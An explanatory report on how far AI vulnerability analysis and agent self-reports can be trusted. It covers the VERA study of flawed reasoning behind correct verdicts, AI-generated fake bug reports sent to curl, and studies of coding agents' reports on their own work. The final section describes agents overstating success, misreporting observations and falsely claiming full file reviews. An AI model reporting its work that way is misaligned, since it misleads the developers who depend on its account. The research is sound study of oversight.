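In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (October 2026), Hu, Ahir and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University describe VERA, a program that makes a model record each step of its analysis in a form, then compares the entries with the code and each other. It deals mainly with C and C++ memory errors, which follow a few simple rules.

### Three states of memory

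A C program requests memory while it runs and gives it back by calling "free". A pointer is a variable that holds the address of that memory, and it still holds the address after the program frees the memory. MITRE, which maintains the CWE catalogue, defines use-after-free as reusing or referencing memory after the program has freed it. By then the memory may belong to another part of the program, so code that uses the old pointer can read or overwrite that part's data.

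Hu and colleagues give each piece of memory one of three states. It starts as NULL, becomes ALLOC when the program allocates it and becomes FREED when the program frees it. They then define three common errors:

- **Use-after-free:** the program reads, writes or passes on memory in the FREED state.
- **Double free:** the program frees memory that is already FREED.
- **Memory leak:** the program loses its last pointer to memory that is still ALLOC, so it can no longer free it.

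Two pointers to the same memory are called aliases. If the program frees the memory through one, using the other afterward is also a use-after-free.

### A free that never happens

The paper's main example removes an entry from a cache, a store of data that a program expects to need again. This is a condensed version:

```c
void evict_entry(cache_t *cache, int key) {
    entry_t *e = cache_lookup(cache, key);
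    if (!e) return;
    cache_remove(cache, key);   /* removes entry e */
    if (--e->refs == 0) {
        free(e->name);
        free(e);
        audit_log("evicted %d: %s", key, e->name);
    }
}
```

"refs" is the number of parts of the program that still use the entry. When it reaches zero, the function frees the entry's name and then the entry itself. The next line writes the name to a log, which is a use-after-free because it reads from "e" after the state of "e" has changed to FREED.

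The model answered "use-after-free" but put it in the wrong place. It assumed that cache_remove frees the entry, which would make reading "refs" on the next line the error. But cache_remove only deletes the key from an index. The model relied on an outdated comment beside the call, "removes entry e", instead of the code. An LLM judge made the same mistake and accepted the explanation.

A benchmark that scored both the verdict and the weakness type would give this answer full marks. But a developer who believed the explanation might move the line that reads "refs" above the call to cache_remove, and the log statement would still read freed memory.

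Removing all comments would be a poor remedy. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) found that comments generally help models fix bugs, but comments generated from the buggy code can mislead them.

### What experts found in free-form explanations

To see how often such mistakes occur, two security experts read four models' explanations of 64 pairs of functions. Each pair consisted of a function with a use-after-free bug and its patched version.

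| Model | Correct verdicts | Vulnerable functions with the right weakness type | Patched functions called vulnerable | Pairs with both versions called vulnerable | Responses citing outside knowledge | Responses with unverifiable claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60% | 16% | 49% | 44% | 2% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 13% | 38% | 33% | 0% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59% | 13% | 46% | 42% | 44% | 34% |
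| Gemma 4 26B | 46% | 3% | 74% | 58% | 0% | 22% |

Guessing would be correct about 50% of the time. The accuracy and false-alarm rates imply that GPT-5.5 flagged about 69% of the vulnerable functions, but it named use-after-free in only 16%, so most of its correct alarms described some other weakness. The same is true of the other three models.

The experts also checked claims based on outside knowledge, such as a reference to a known CVE. Only Sonnet 5 made enough of these claims for a meaningful error rate, and 61% of them were wrong.

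The paper's abstract and text give some figures that don't match the table, which is safer to rely on. The abstract reports that "approximately 60%" of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, but the table contains no such figure. Its 61% is the share of Sonnet 5's outside citations that were wrong, and it doesn't separate correct verdicts from incorrect ones. Adding Sonnet 5's wrong citations (61% of 44%, or about 27%) to its unverifiable claims (34%) also gives about 61%, but this sum is valid only if no response had both faults, and it would be a share of all responses, not just those with correct verdicts. For the other three models, the same sum is at most 28%. The text also puts the share of pairs with both versions flagged at up to 80%, while the highest figure in the table is 58%.

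One of the paper's examples shows that outside knowledge is hard to check, even for experts. Sonnet 5 called both versions of a Linux function, kvm_ioctl_create_device, vulnerable and cited CVE-2019-6974. Hu and colleagues count this as an error because they say that CVE is a reference-counting defect and "not a UAF" (use-after-free). But the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, *CVE-2019-6974 Detail*, describes a reference-counting mistake that leads to a use-after-free. The citation may still be wrong, because the test pair may come from an earlier use-after-free in the same function, which Red Hat's *CVE-2016-10150* describes.

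The unverifiable claims mostly concerned code that the model hadn't seen. Sonnet 5 called another Linux function, disk_seqf_stop, safe because, it claimed, the system always calls it with valid data by accepted convention. According to NVD's *CVE-2016-7910 Detail*, the known vulnerability in this function arises because the stop operation can run even if the matching start operation has failed. The convention therefore didn't guarantee safety.

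### The form that the model fills in

VERA replaces the free-form explanation with a structured record in four parts. The record for the cache example shows where the reasoning went wrong.

| Part of the record | What it must contain | The model's entries | What the code does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Pointers, their starting states and all memory operations | cache_lookup allocates "e", cache_remove frees it and the next line reads "refs" | cache_remove frees nothing; the record omits both real frees and the log message |
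| Trace | Each possible path and the state changes along it | "e" becomes FREED at cache_remove | "e" stays ALLOC until free(e) |
| Weakness checks | A finding for each type of weakness | Use-after-free found | Correct type |
| Conclusion | The verdict and the rule it depends on | Vulnerable | Correct verdict |

When each reasoning step is a separate entry, a program can check a false claim that memory was freed by searching the code for a matching operation. In ordinary prose, that claim might be only half of a sentence.

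Asking for a record may also change the analysis. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) describes a template that makes a coding agent state its premises and trace each test before reaching a conclusion. In one case, the agent noticed that a patch would break some tests, which it had missed when reasoning informally. VERA therefore measures the quality of models' reasoning when they have to fill in the form, which may differ from the quality of the explanations developers usually read.

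Other systems divide the work differently. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) has an agent write its explanation, then uses a model to convert it into formal claims. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection* (2026) uses the model to sort and interpret evidence but never to decide whether the code is safe, on the grounds that a model tends to accept a safety condition as soon as it can write a fluent reason for it.

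### Eight ways the reasoning can fail

VERA runs one check for each of eight failure types. Ordinary software runs five of the checks, an LLM runs two, and one uses both.

| Failure | Example | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Scope error | The record leaves out a pointer or lists an operation that isn't in the code | Program |
| Outside assumption | The model infers from a function's name or comment that it frees memory | LLM |
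| Wrong state change | Memory becomes FREED at a line that frees nothing | Program |
| Alias error | One pointer is FREED, but another pointer to the same memory is still ALLOC | LLM |
| Missing step | The trace follows a pointer but skips a call to "free" | Program |
| Invented path | The trace uses a route that doesn't exist, or the wrong condition for taking it | Program |
| Dead code | The argument depends on code that can never run | Program |
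| Inconsistent verdict | The record reports a weakness and concludes that the code is safe | Program and LLM |

In the cache example, the scope check flags the missing frees, the state check flags the unsupported change to FREED, and the assumption check should flag the reliance on the comment. Any definite failure counts as a major error, even if the verdict is correct. If the evidence might be in code that VERA can't access, VERA issues a warning instead.

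Some of the mechanical checks cover less than a reader might expect from their names. As the paper describes it, the path check only confirms that every path in a record's trace is also declared in the record. A record could still pass with a path's condition reversed, such as "when the pointer is not null" for a branch that runs when the pointer is null.

To test whether the eight types cover real mistakes, Hu and colleagues had three LLMs list the errors in 3,000 records without showing them the categories. All but 21 of the 41,365 reported errors fitted one of the types. Among the errors concerning paths, about 91% were complaints about vague conditions, and the rest were mostly references to undeclared paths. DeepSeek-V3 reported about twice as many errors as either GPT-4.1 or Mistral Large in the same records, which shows how much LLM judges vary.

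### Planting errors to test the judge

Nobody has a large collection of records in which experts have marked every reasoning error, so Hu and colleagues planted errors themselves. They made 2,768 altered copies of records written by Sonnet 5, using records with no known major errors where possible. The changes included deleting a step from the trace, reversing the order of two state changes and flipping the verdict. Because they knew which error they had planted, they could count how often the corresponding check caught it. They counted a false alarm when a check reacted to an error planted for a different check.

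For comparison, LLMs also performed all eight checks on the same records. The table shows the share of planted errors caught, followed by a slash and the false-alarm rate, both as ranges across five weakness types.

| Check | VERA | GPT-4.1 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 53–68% / 0% | 53–75% / 3–15% | 98–100% / 0–2% |
| Wrong state change | 100% / 1–5% | 0–50% / 5–16% | 100% / 0–1% |
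| Missing step | 59–71% / 0% | 10–44% / 2–11% | 94–100% / 0–1% |
| Invented path | 100% / 0% | 68–75% / 0–3% | 99–100% / 9–26% |
| Dead code | 44–91% / 0% | 20–35% / 0% | 100% / 15–22% |
| Inconsistent verdict | 100% / 0–2% | 86–100% / 0% | 89–100% / 14–19% |

VERA's mechanical checks almost never raised a false alarm, and three of them caught every planted error. GPT-4.1 was particularly bad at noticing wrong state changes and missing steps. The paper's own table contradicts its conclusion that VERA matched or outperformed the LLM judge on every mechanical check. In that table, Mistral Large caught far more scope errors and missing steps than VERA, with almost no false alarms.

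The other two checks depend on which LLM runs them. VERA caught 20% to 47% of the planted assumptions with GPT-4.1 and at least 90% with Mistral Large. The stale comment caused this kind of error, so the choice of LLM matters a good deal.

Planted errors also favor a program that checks structure. A reference to an undeclared path is easy to insert and detect, but a model that misreads a condition may still produce a well-structured record. Hu and colleagues reply that their alterations match the errors the three LLMs had reported. That supports their choice of categories but doesn't show that planted errors are as hard to find as natural ones.

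### Flaws behind correct and incorrect verdicts

The main experiment used 851 pairs of functions and six models, including Sonnet 5, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.8. Five of the models produced a usable record at least 97% of the time, and the sixth, Nemotron 3 Nano, did so about 75% of the time. The table shows how often the records failed each mechanical check.

| Check | Failed, correct verdicts | Failed, incorrect verdicts |
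|---|---|---|
| Scope | 51% | 48% |
| Wrong state change | 39% | 39% |
| Missing step | 31% | 31% |
| Invented path | 23% | 22% |
| Dead code | 0% | 0% |
| Inconsistent verdict | 64% | 59% |

Reasoning flaws were as common behind correct verdicts as behind incorrect ones. Hu and colleagues conclude that models are often right for the wrong reasons. Lu and colleagues' results agree, with unmatched causes behind 30.3% of correct verdicts. If the models were mostly guessing, as their accuracy in the hand audit suggests, a correct verdict would be weak evidence that the reasoning behind it was sound.

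Clerical mistakes could also explain the equal rates. A record can fail the scope check by omitting an operation that has nothing to do with the vulnerability. If many of the failures are of this kind, they would appear equally often whether the verdict was right or wrong. Experts would need to check a sample of the flagged records to tell the two explanations apart, and the paper reports no such check.

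Some flagged contradictions are clearly serious enough to justify a developer's distrust of the analysis. In its record for disk_seqf_stop, Sonnet 5 set a pointer to NULL, used it in the next step and then reported that the code had no null-pointer error.

The models also tended to raise the same false alarms. All six called the same 103 safe functions vulnerable, while only 37 real vulnerabilities were missed by all six. VERA found an error in 98% of the records for those 103 functions. But the paper's other figures imply that VERA found errors in at least 91% of the records in its comparison with LLM judges, so 98% is not much higher than usual. A security team that discarded every report in which VERA found an error would have almost none left. VERA's individual messages, such as "nothing in the code frees this pointer at line 11", seem more useful because they show an analyst where to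 look.

### What the judges missed

For comparison with VERA's mechanical checks, the models also explained each function in ordinary prose, and an LLM judged each explanation as a whole. When VERA had flagged a record, the judge found no error 86.8% of the time, which is the paper's best-known figure.

VERA's own flags are therefore the standard, and no human confirmed them. The judge read the prose explanation, which was a separate response from the record. If a model left an operation out of the record but described it correctly in prose, the judge's approval would count as a miss. The figure measures how often two methods disagreed about two versions of the reasoning, and it may greatly overstate how many real errors the judge overlooked.

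It also doesn't fit the paper's agreement table, which implies that the judges missed at most 59% to 78% of the flagged records, depending on the LLM. The 86.8% may count individual failed checks instead, because a record can fail several.

Another comparison is better evidence against free-form judging because it doesn't depend on VERA. Hu and colleagues had the same LLMs judge the same prose explanations again, using a prompt that listed the eight failure types. Each LLM found errors in many more explanations and disagreed with its own earlier judgments in 57% to 76% of cases. Judgments that depend so heavily on the prompt's wording aren't a reliable check.

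LLM judges do much better when they are given the real cause. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) used a judge that compared each finding with evidence about the known vulnerability, and it agreed with two human annotators on 48 of 50 findings. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), another version of the study of 114 CVEs, reports 94.75% accuracy for a GPT-5 judge that had the reference cause. Matching an explanation to a known answer is easier than finding an error in the explanation. Reviewers of new code have no known answer to compare with, and neither did the judges in VERA's experiment or those that accepted false review comments.

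### Code outside the slice and records written after the fact

VERA covers five weaknesses in C and C++: use-after-free, double free, memory leaks, null pointer use and failure to release other resources, such as open files. Hu and colleagues suggest that the approach could work for anything with a clear sequence of states, including network connections and login sessions. The approach would be harder to apply to a missing permission check or a business rule, where the code may have no equivalent of "allocated" and "freed".

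The models and VERA also work from only a slice of the program, usually a few functions. This lets them check code without building the whole project, but the slice can leave out important code. Models flagged 75% of the functions that failed to release a resource and 73% of the safe ones, because the release often happens outside the slice. In one record, a model filled the gap by inventing a call, "nullify(image)". VERA can detect that the call isn't in the slice, but an analyst must search the rest of the project to find out whether something else releases the resource. Aliases can be missed in the same way, because a function outside the slice may keep another pointer to the same memory.

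A sparse record gives VERA less to check, so a model can look more careful by writing less. Even when a record is complete and consistent, the model may have settled on its verdict first and then filled in steps to support it. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found signs of this in five small models that answered yes-or-no questions. Before a model had written any reasoning, a simple classifier could usually predict the model's final answer from its internal activations. On three of the four tasks, the classifier scored between 0.81 and 1.00, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

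Cox and colleagues then altered the models' activations to push them toward the wrong answer. Some models supported it with invented facts, for example that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. Others stated true facts and drew a conclusion that didn't follow. VERA might catch either kind of mistake in a record, but it would pass a record whose steps were true and consistent even if those steps had played no part in the verdict.

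None of these questions involved code, and the classifier did worst on logical deduction, where it scored 0.69 to 0.88. Models may settle on an answer later when working through the problem helps them, and tracing memory through a program could be such a problem. Researchers could use the hint test to find out, by correcting the stale comment in the cache example, leaving the code alone and checking whether the model still records a free at cache_remove.

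## Invented vulnerability reports sent to the curl project

Benchmarks show that models often give the wrong cause for a vulnerability, and in late 2023 strangers began sending such explanations to curl's developers as security reports. curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, used in phones, cars, game consoles and servers. Daniel Stenberg, who founded and still leads the project, estimates in *The pressure* that curl has about thirty billion installations. He has published figures on the security reports for years, along with many of those the project rejected.

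### Why the team had to read every report

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report real vulnerabilities. The curl project opened its bounty in April 2019 on HackerOne, a platform that handles such reports for many organizations. The bounty paid from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), an account of a talk by Stenberg.

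The security team can't skip a plausible report, because a real flaw would expose a great many users. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg writes that each report occupied three or four of the team's seven members for 30 minutes to three hours each. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report. Some members have only about three hours a week for curl, so one bad report could use up all of that time.

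### The first invented reports

Stenberg first complained publicly about AI-written reports in January 2024, in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*. The program had by then received 415 reports, of which 64 (15%) were confirmed vulnerabilities, 77 (19%) were mostly ordinary bugs, and the other 66% were neither. People had long searched the code for suspicious patterns and sent in the results unchecked, but the team could usually dismiss those reports quickly. The AI-written reports looked better, so they took longer to reject.

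One of his two examples was easy to dismiss. The day before the project was due to publish details of a serious vulnerability, CVE-2023-38545, a user claimed that the code changes for it had already leaked. The user said they had used Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. The report mixed up details of older vulnerabilities, whose fixes were public as intended.

The other example took most of a day to resolve. On 28 December 2023, a user reported a buffer overflow in curl's code for WebSocket, a protocol for two-way connections. The report was neat and detailed, it proposed a fix, and its sender had a decent reputation score on HackerOne. Stenberg spent 19 minutes reading the code three times without finding the overflow, then asked where it was supposed to happen. The user's replies contained more false claims, and he closed the report that afternoon.

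A reader commenting on Stenberg's post explained that the report had flagged a call to strcpy, which is risky in general, without working through the surrounding checks that kept the copy within bounds. This is the same mistake as calling the strcpy function in the first section vulnerable after someone has added a length check. Two later entries on Stenberg's list of bogus reports also have strcpy in their titles.

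### A debugger session that never happened

In May 2025, the HackerOne user evilginx (2025) claimed in *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* to have found a new attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, the latest version of the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. HTTP/3 carries several streams of data over one connection. According to the report, a malicious server could make these streams depend on each other in a circle, and so corrupt curl's memory and perhaps run its own code on the user's computer.

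According to Brockmeier, the report named a function that did not exist in curl and included output from a fake session in GDB, a debugger that shows what a program was doing when it stopped. The report also had numbered sections, commands for setting up a modified server, a demonstration of the attack and an analysis of the resulting crash.

The report's rationale was fabricated, since both the code and the crash were invented. A search for the function's name would have shown this in seconds, yet Stenberg said he had wasted "far too much time" on the report, which he put down to inexperience. A developer reading a crash trace normally asks why the function failed and has little reason to wonder whether it exists.

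### When good writing stopped being evidence of work

Before language models, a detailed report took a long time to write. A working demonstration and a crash trace were especially hard to produce without a real bug, so a maintainer could reasonably take them as evidence that someone had investigated. A model can write convincing versions of both in minutes, whether or not the bug exists.

Stenberg learned to spot other signs, including excessive politeness, perfect English, capitalized titles and too many bullet points. These suggest that a model wrote the text, but not that the claim is false. He had acknowledged in 2024 that people who aren't fluent in English might use AI to describe a real finding.

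Machine-written reports also took longer to read. *[Daniel's week] December 27, 2025*, Stenberg mentions a 736-line report that Stenberg thought needed only 20 lines. The project received nine reports that week and confirmed one, and some of the others took a long time to refute.

### From disclosure to the end of the bounty

In May 2025 Stenberg announced two new rules, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. Anyone submitting a report had to say whether they had used AI, and those who said yes could expect follow-up questions to test their understanding. The project would also immediately ban anyone who sent "AI slop", Stenberg's term for worthless machine-written reports. He added that curl had not yet received a valid report made with AI help.

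Neither rule worked for long. After three or four reports, people stopped admitting that they had used AI, and a banned user could open a new account the next day. Stenberg also ridiculed the worst reports in public, which helped somewhat but did not stop people from sending them.

By July 2025 the project was receiving about two reports a week, of which about 20% were AI slop and 5% were genuine vulnerabilities. Stenberg considered charging a fee to submit a report, refundable if the report was sound. He decided against it because international payments would create more work and a fee could keep out people with real findings.

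In mid-January 2026, the curl project received seven reports within sixteen hours. According to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] January 16, 2026*, some described real bugs, but after a good deal of work the team concluded that none was a vulnerability. The project had already received twenty reports that year. Stenberg planned to end the bounty to remove the incentive for poorly researched reports, "AI generated or not".

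The bounty ended on 31 January 2026, after paying more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. In the announcement, Stenberg wrote that the share of reports that proved to be vulnerabilities had dropped from somewhat above 15% in earlier years to below 5% since the start of 2025. If each report takes the team at least 1.5 hours, the minimum time needed to find one real vulnerability rose from about 10 hours to about 30.

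### Money, carelessness and model error

The fall in the confirmation rate doesn't measure how often models invented vulnerabilities. If the team had discarded all recognizable slop in the first half of 2025, genuine vulnerabilities would still have made up only about 6% of the remaining reports (5 of 80). Stenberg suspected that AI had also misled many of the other reporters, but he couldn't prove it. He also suggested that researchers might have found the easier vulnerabilities during the program's first five years, which would have lowered the rate even without AI.

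Stenberg considered money a large part of the problem. He thought the $10,000 top reward explained why reporters labeled everything critical. But according to figures from HackerOne, reports to other open-source programs that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, stayed flat or fell slightly while reports to curl rose sharply. Something besides the rewards must have drawn people to curl, but Stenberg doesn't say what.

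He also distinguishes between careless reporters and those acting in bad faith. Many people seem to believe they are helping, because advertising has convinced them that a chatbot can find vulnerabilities. Others exaggerate whatever they find and argue at length for its importance, but never help fix it. In both cases a person chose to send the claim without confirming that it was true. The model may have invented the HTTP/3 function, but anyone who searched curl's code for it before submitting the report would have found that it didn't exist.

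Checking AI findings made a large difference even during the worst period. By February 2026, AI tools had helped Stenberg find more than 100 bugs that compilers, conventional code analyzers and security audits had missed. The tools could detect, for instance, a comment that didn't match the code beside it. Someone who knew curl then decided which findings were real and important.

### Better reports, and more of them

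When the bounty ended, the project moved its security reports to GitHub, the site that hosts curl's code. Ending the bounty at first seemed to reduce the number of reports, though Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026* notes that some slop had already reached the new inbox. The project soon found that GitHub offered no way to publish rejected reports or label them as slop, and Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, announced a return to HackerOne from 1 March, still without rewards.

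Then the reports improved. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem, although almost every report now involved AI. The confirmation rate had recovered to about 15% or 16%, and reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. When a reader asked what curl had changed, Stenberg (writing as bagder, 2026) replied that the project had changed nothing and "the tooling changed".

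The project had stopped paying for reports only weeks earlier, and some of the improvement may have come from discouraging the least careful reporters. But developers from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they had seen the same trend. A change in one project's bounty couldn't have improved the reports sent to all the others.

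The curl developers' workload did not fall when the quality of reports improved. By late May the project was receiving more than one report a day, and Stenberg was spending most of his time on them. Developers can close a false report once they refute it, but a true one requires them to write a patch, find the version that introduced the flaw and publish an advisory. The project refused all vulnerability reports in July so that its developers could rest. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the release after next, planned for October, which would fix 22 vulnerabilities at once.

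Since 26 October, reporters have had to post low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities publicly on GitHub and send only more serious ones privately through HackerOne. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg invites anyone to comment on whether a reported problem is a vulnerability and how serious it is. The project made this change because it had too many good reports, whereas it had adopted the earlier rules because it could no longer trust the reports it received. The project still does not pay a bounty for reports.

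### How recent AI findings held up

Two scans with Anthropic's tools show how the errors have changed. In May 2026 someone with access to the company's Mythos model used it to scan curl, and in November its OSS Scanner, a service that checks important open-source projects, sent the curl team 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The table compares the team's decisions on the findings from these scans with its decisions on the reports it had received by January 2024.

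| Source | Claimed vulnerabilities | Confirmed | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reports up to January 2024 | 415 | 64 (15%) | 77 (19%) | 274 (66%) |
| Mythos, May 2026 | 5 | 1 (20%) | 1 (20%) | 3 (60%) |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 (11%) | 36 (80%) | 4 (9%) |

The Mythos report called its five findings "confirmed". The curl team rejected three of them, which described behavior that curl's documentation already explained. The report also listed about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms.

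In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg concludes that the scanner's reports were high quality but that it labeled far too many bugs as vulnerabilities. The project had also become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, which probably reduced the number confirmed. Most of the scanner's errors were therefore about how serious a real bug was. A maintainer still has to correct these errors, but the work also produces a bug fix.

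One finding was much worse because it identified curl's safe method as the flaw and recommended an inferior one. If the team had accepted the explanation and applied the patch, they would have introduced the vulnerability that the report warned about.

Reports from outsiders have been less accurate than the scanner's. About 43% of those sent earlier in 2026 described ordinary bugs, and 15% or 16% of April's described real vulnerabilities. That leaves roughly 40% that described neither, though some of these may have been duplicates of valid reports. Stenberg nevertheless says that invented reports have practically disappeared since the spring.

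Anthropic's scanner also helped find one of the worst flaws in curl in years, the use-after-free CVE-2026-92392. A malicious server that interrupted an upload in a particular way could fill the freed memory with its own data and, under conditions hard to meet in practice, run code on the user's computer. An Anthropic researcher reported the flaw on 15 September with a complete setup for reproducing it, and the team confirmed it within hours.

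Like the fake HTTP/3 report, the 2026 report alleged that a hostile server could corrupt curl's memory through a protocol that carries several streams at once. A maintainer could not have told the two apart by how plausible they sounded. The important difference was that the team could use the 2026 report to trigger the fault themselves, but had to take the fake report's crash trace on trust.

Stenberg now advises reporters to include a program that triggers the flaw, because otherwise the team must write one before it can confirm and fix the problem. He also asks for a short opening paragraph written by a person. He thinks someone who can't explain the flaw and its effects in a few sentences doesn't understand it well enough to report it.

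## What coding agents claim about their own work

A coding agent usually ends a task by reporting what it changed, what it tested and whether the work is finished. These reports often contain unsupported claims, meaning statements that the agent's log contradicts or does not establish. The log lists the files the agent read, the edits it made, the commands it ran and the output it received. Some papers call this "unfaithful reporting", but they compare the report with the agent's actions, not with the reasoning behind a verdict.

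### Why developers rely on the report

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents, 12 of whom worked at the same company as the researchers. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never looked at its reasoning on their own initiative. They checked the results afterward, often with shortcuts such as judging the work by the agent's plan or treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

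The developers had practical reasons for this. Agents produced a lot of code, which they found harder to understand than their own. Each time an agent corrected something, the developers had to review the whole change again in case the agent had altered something else. One developer still read and approved every line of serious work, but others let agents work almost unsupervised on prototypes.

Agents now write nearly all of the code in many projects. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote at least 99% of the code the developer committed. That share rose from under 20% in February to over 50% about eight months later. A developer who hasn't written any of the code will often read the agent's report first to find out what the code does. Another agent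 that continues the work later may start from the same report.

### A database fix that created no tables

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used SWE-chat to study errors in agents' reports on their own work. In one session, a user asked an agent to fix a program that kept failing because its database tables were missing. The agent added calls to a routine that sets up the database and reported that the tables would now exist before the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors.

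When the user objected, the agent looked at the routine again and found that it discarded every statement it was supposed to run. The routine split a file of SQL, the language used to give commands to databases, into chunks. It then skipped any chunk that began with a comment, and every chunk did. This invented sketch has the same fault:

```python
schema = """
-- Stores checkpoints
CREATE TABLE checkpoints (id TEXT);
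-- Stores sessions
CREATE TABLE sessions (id TEXT);
"""

for chunk in schema.split(";"):
    chunk = chunk.strip()
    if not chunk or chunk.startswith("--"):   # skip comments
        continue
    database.execute(chunk)
```

In SQL, "--" starts a comment that runs to the end of the line. The loop is meant to skip comments, but each comment is in the same chunk as the command below it, so the loop skips both. The program finishes without an error message and creates no tables.

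The agent had made a real edit in a sensible place, and a reviewer who read only the new lines would have seen the right function calls. To find the fault, the reviewer would have needed to read the routine itself or check whether the database contained any tables.

### Four kinds of unsupported claim

Yang and colleagues collected similar cases, starting with 1,221 examples of inaccurate self-reporting from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They kept those in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then conceded or corrected it. This left 395 claims, and the records showed what was wrong with 339 of them.

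| Category | Claims | Share of 339 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after pushing its changes to the wrong repository, so the pull request never received them. |
| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending tasks. There were ten: six old ones and the four it had just added. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | The agent blamed silent audio on one component, which it said carried no sound. Its tests had not isolated that component. |
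| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | The agent said its fix was already in a pull request, but the project had merged that request over an hour before the fix existed. |

The shares add up to 103.3% because a claim could belong to more than one category. The 339 claims received 350 category labels.

Most of these claims were false assurances that the work was complete or would behave correctly, and a small minority were false reasons, such as the wrong cause for a bug. Of the 42 faulty explanations, 25 presented an unproven cause as established and 17 stated an incorrect rule about how a tool or program behaves. A developer who checks only the agent's diagnosis would miss the more common false assurances.

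However, the selection method probably exaggerates the difference. A user who restarts a server and sees the old error knows at once that the agent was wrong to say it had fixed the problem. If the repair works but the agent gave the wrong cause, the user may never notice.

The 235 overstated claims fell into three slightly overlapping types. In 110, the agent called something complete when a required part was missing. In 71, the agent had said the program would handle a condition under which it failed. For example, one agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. The page still requested 100 results at a time, so the new default had no effect.

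In 56, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof that the whole thing worked, as in the database case. Another agent tested a plugin by itself with a simulated client, and it started in 19 milliseconds. The agent reported that the plugin should start normally, but it hung as soon as the user tried it in OpenCode, the program that used it. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent should have reported the test result and added, "Startup in OpenCode remains to be checked".

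The debugger session sent to curl was invented, but in these cases the tests passed and the edits existed. Confirming that the tests passed would not be enough to verify the agent's claim. A reviewer would also need to know which version the agent tested, under what conditions, and whether it delivered that version.

*AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build or improve other agents, gives some evidence that claims of success deserve more suspicion than admissions of failure. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or only partial completion. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in both test cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

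### How often reports contain unsupported claims

To measure how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 500 sessions, because they had selected the 339 disputed claims for being wrong. They took one report from each session where they could, and had 435 left after removing those that were outside the study's scope or that they couldn't assess. One researcher checked each report against the records, and another verified the result.

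The researchers found at least one unsupported claim in 162 reports, or 37.24%. Of these, 62 had one such claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. The true share may be higher, because the researchers did not count claims as unsupported when the records were insufficient to check them.

Most individual claims were still sound. The study's detection scores cover 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports and imply that about 484 (21%) were unsupported. At least 336 of those came from reports with three or more unsupported claims, so a minority of reports contained most of them.

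Tang and colleagues also found that the problem was common in 20,574 sessions from SWE-chat and another collection. They identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work, and 22.58% of these involved inaccurate self-reporting. This share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, but false reports didn't necessarily become more frequent, because the overall rate of corrections and objections fell. When the researchers analyzed code-editor and command-line sessions separately, the share didn't show a statistically significant increase in either group. Some of the growth may therefore reflect a shift toward command-line sessions, where inaccurate reports made up a larger share of the episodes.

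### Claims to have read every file

A controlled experiment avoids some of the problems of logs from volunteers. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) ran one for *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave 12 models five review tasks, including a security audit and a check of whether payment software was ready for release. Each task required reading a set of files small enough for the model to process at once. The researchers used the logs to check which files each agent had opened, and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge what the agent claimed about this in its report.

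The standard was lenient, since a file counted if the agent read one distinctive line of it. Even so, agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). In 80.4% of those runs, the report either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap.

| Model | Read something from every file | Disclosed the gap | Did not mention the gap | Claimed a full review falsely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
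| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 21% | 8% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| All 12 models | 32.1% | 13.3% | 18.7% | 35.9% |

Grok 4.6 made the fewest false claims in this table, but mainly because its reports usually left out how much it had read. Models that omit this information would score better on a measure that counted only false statements.

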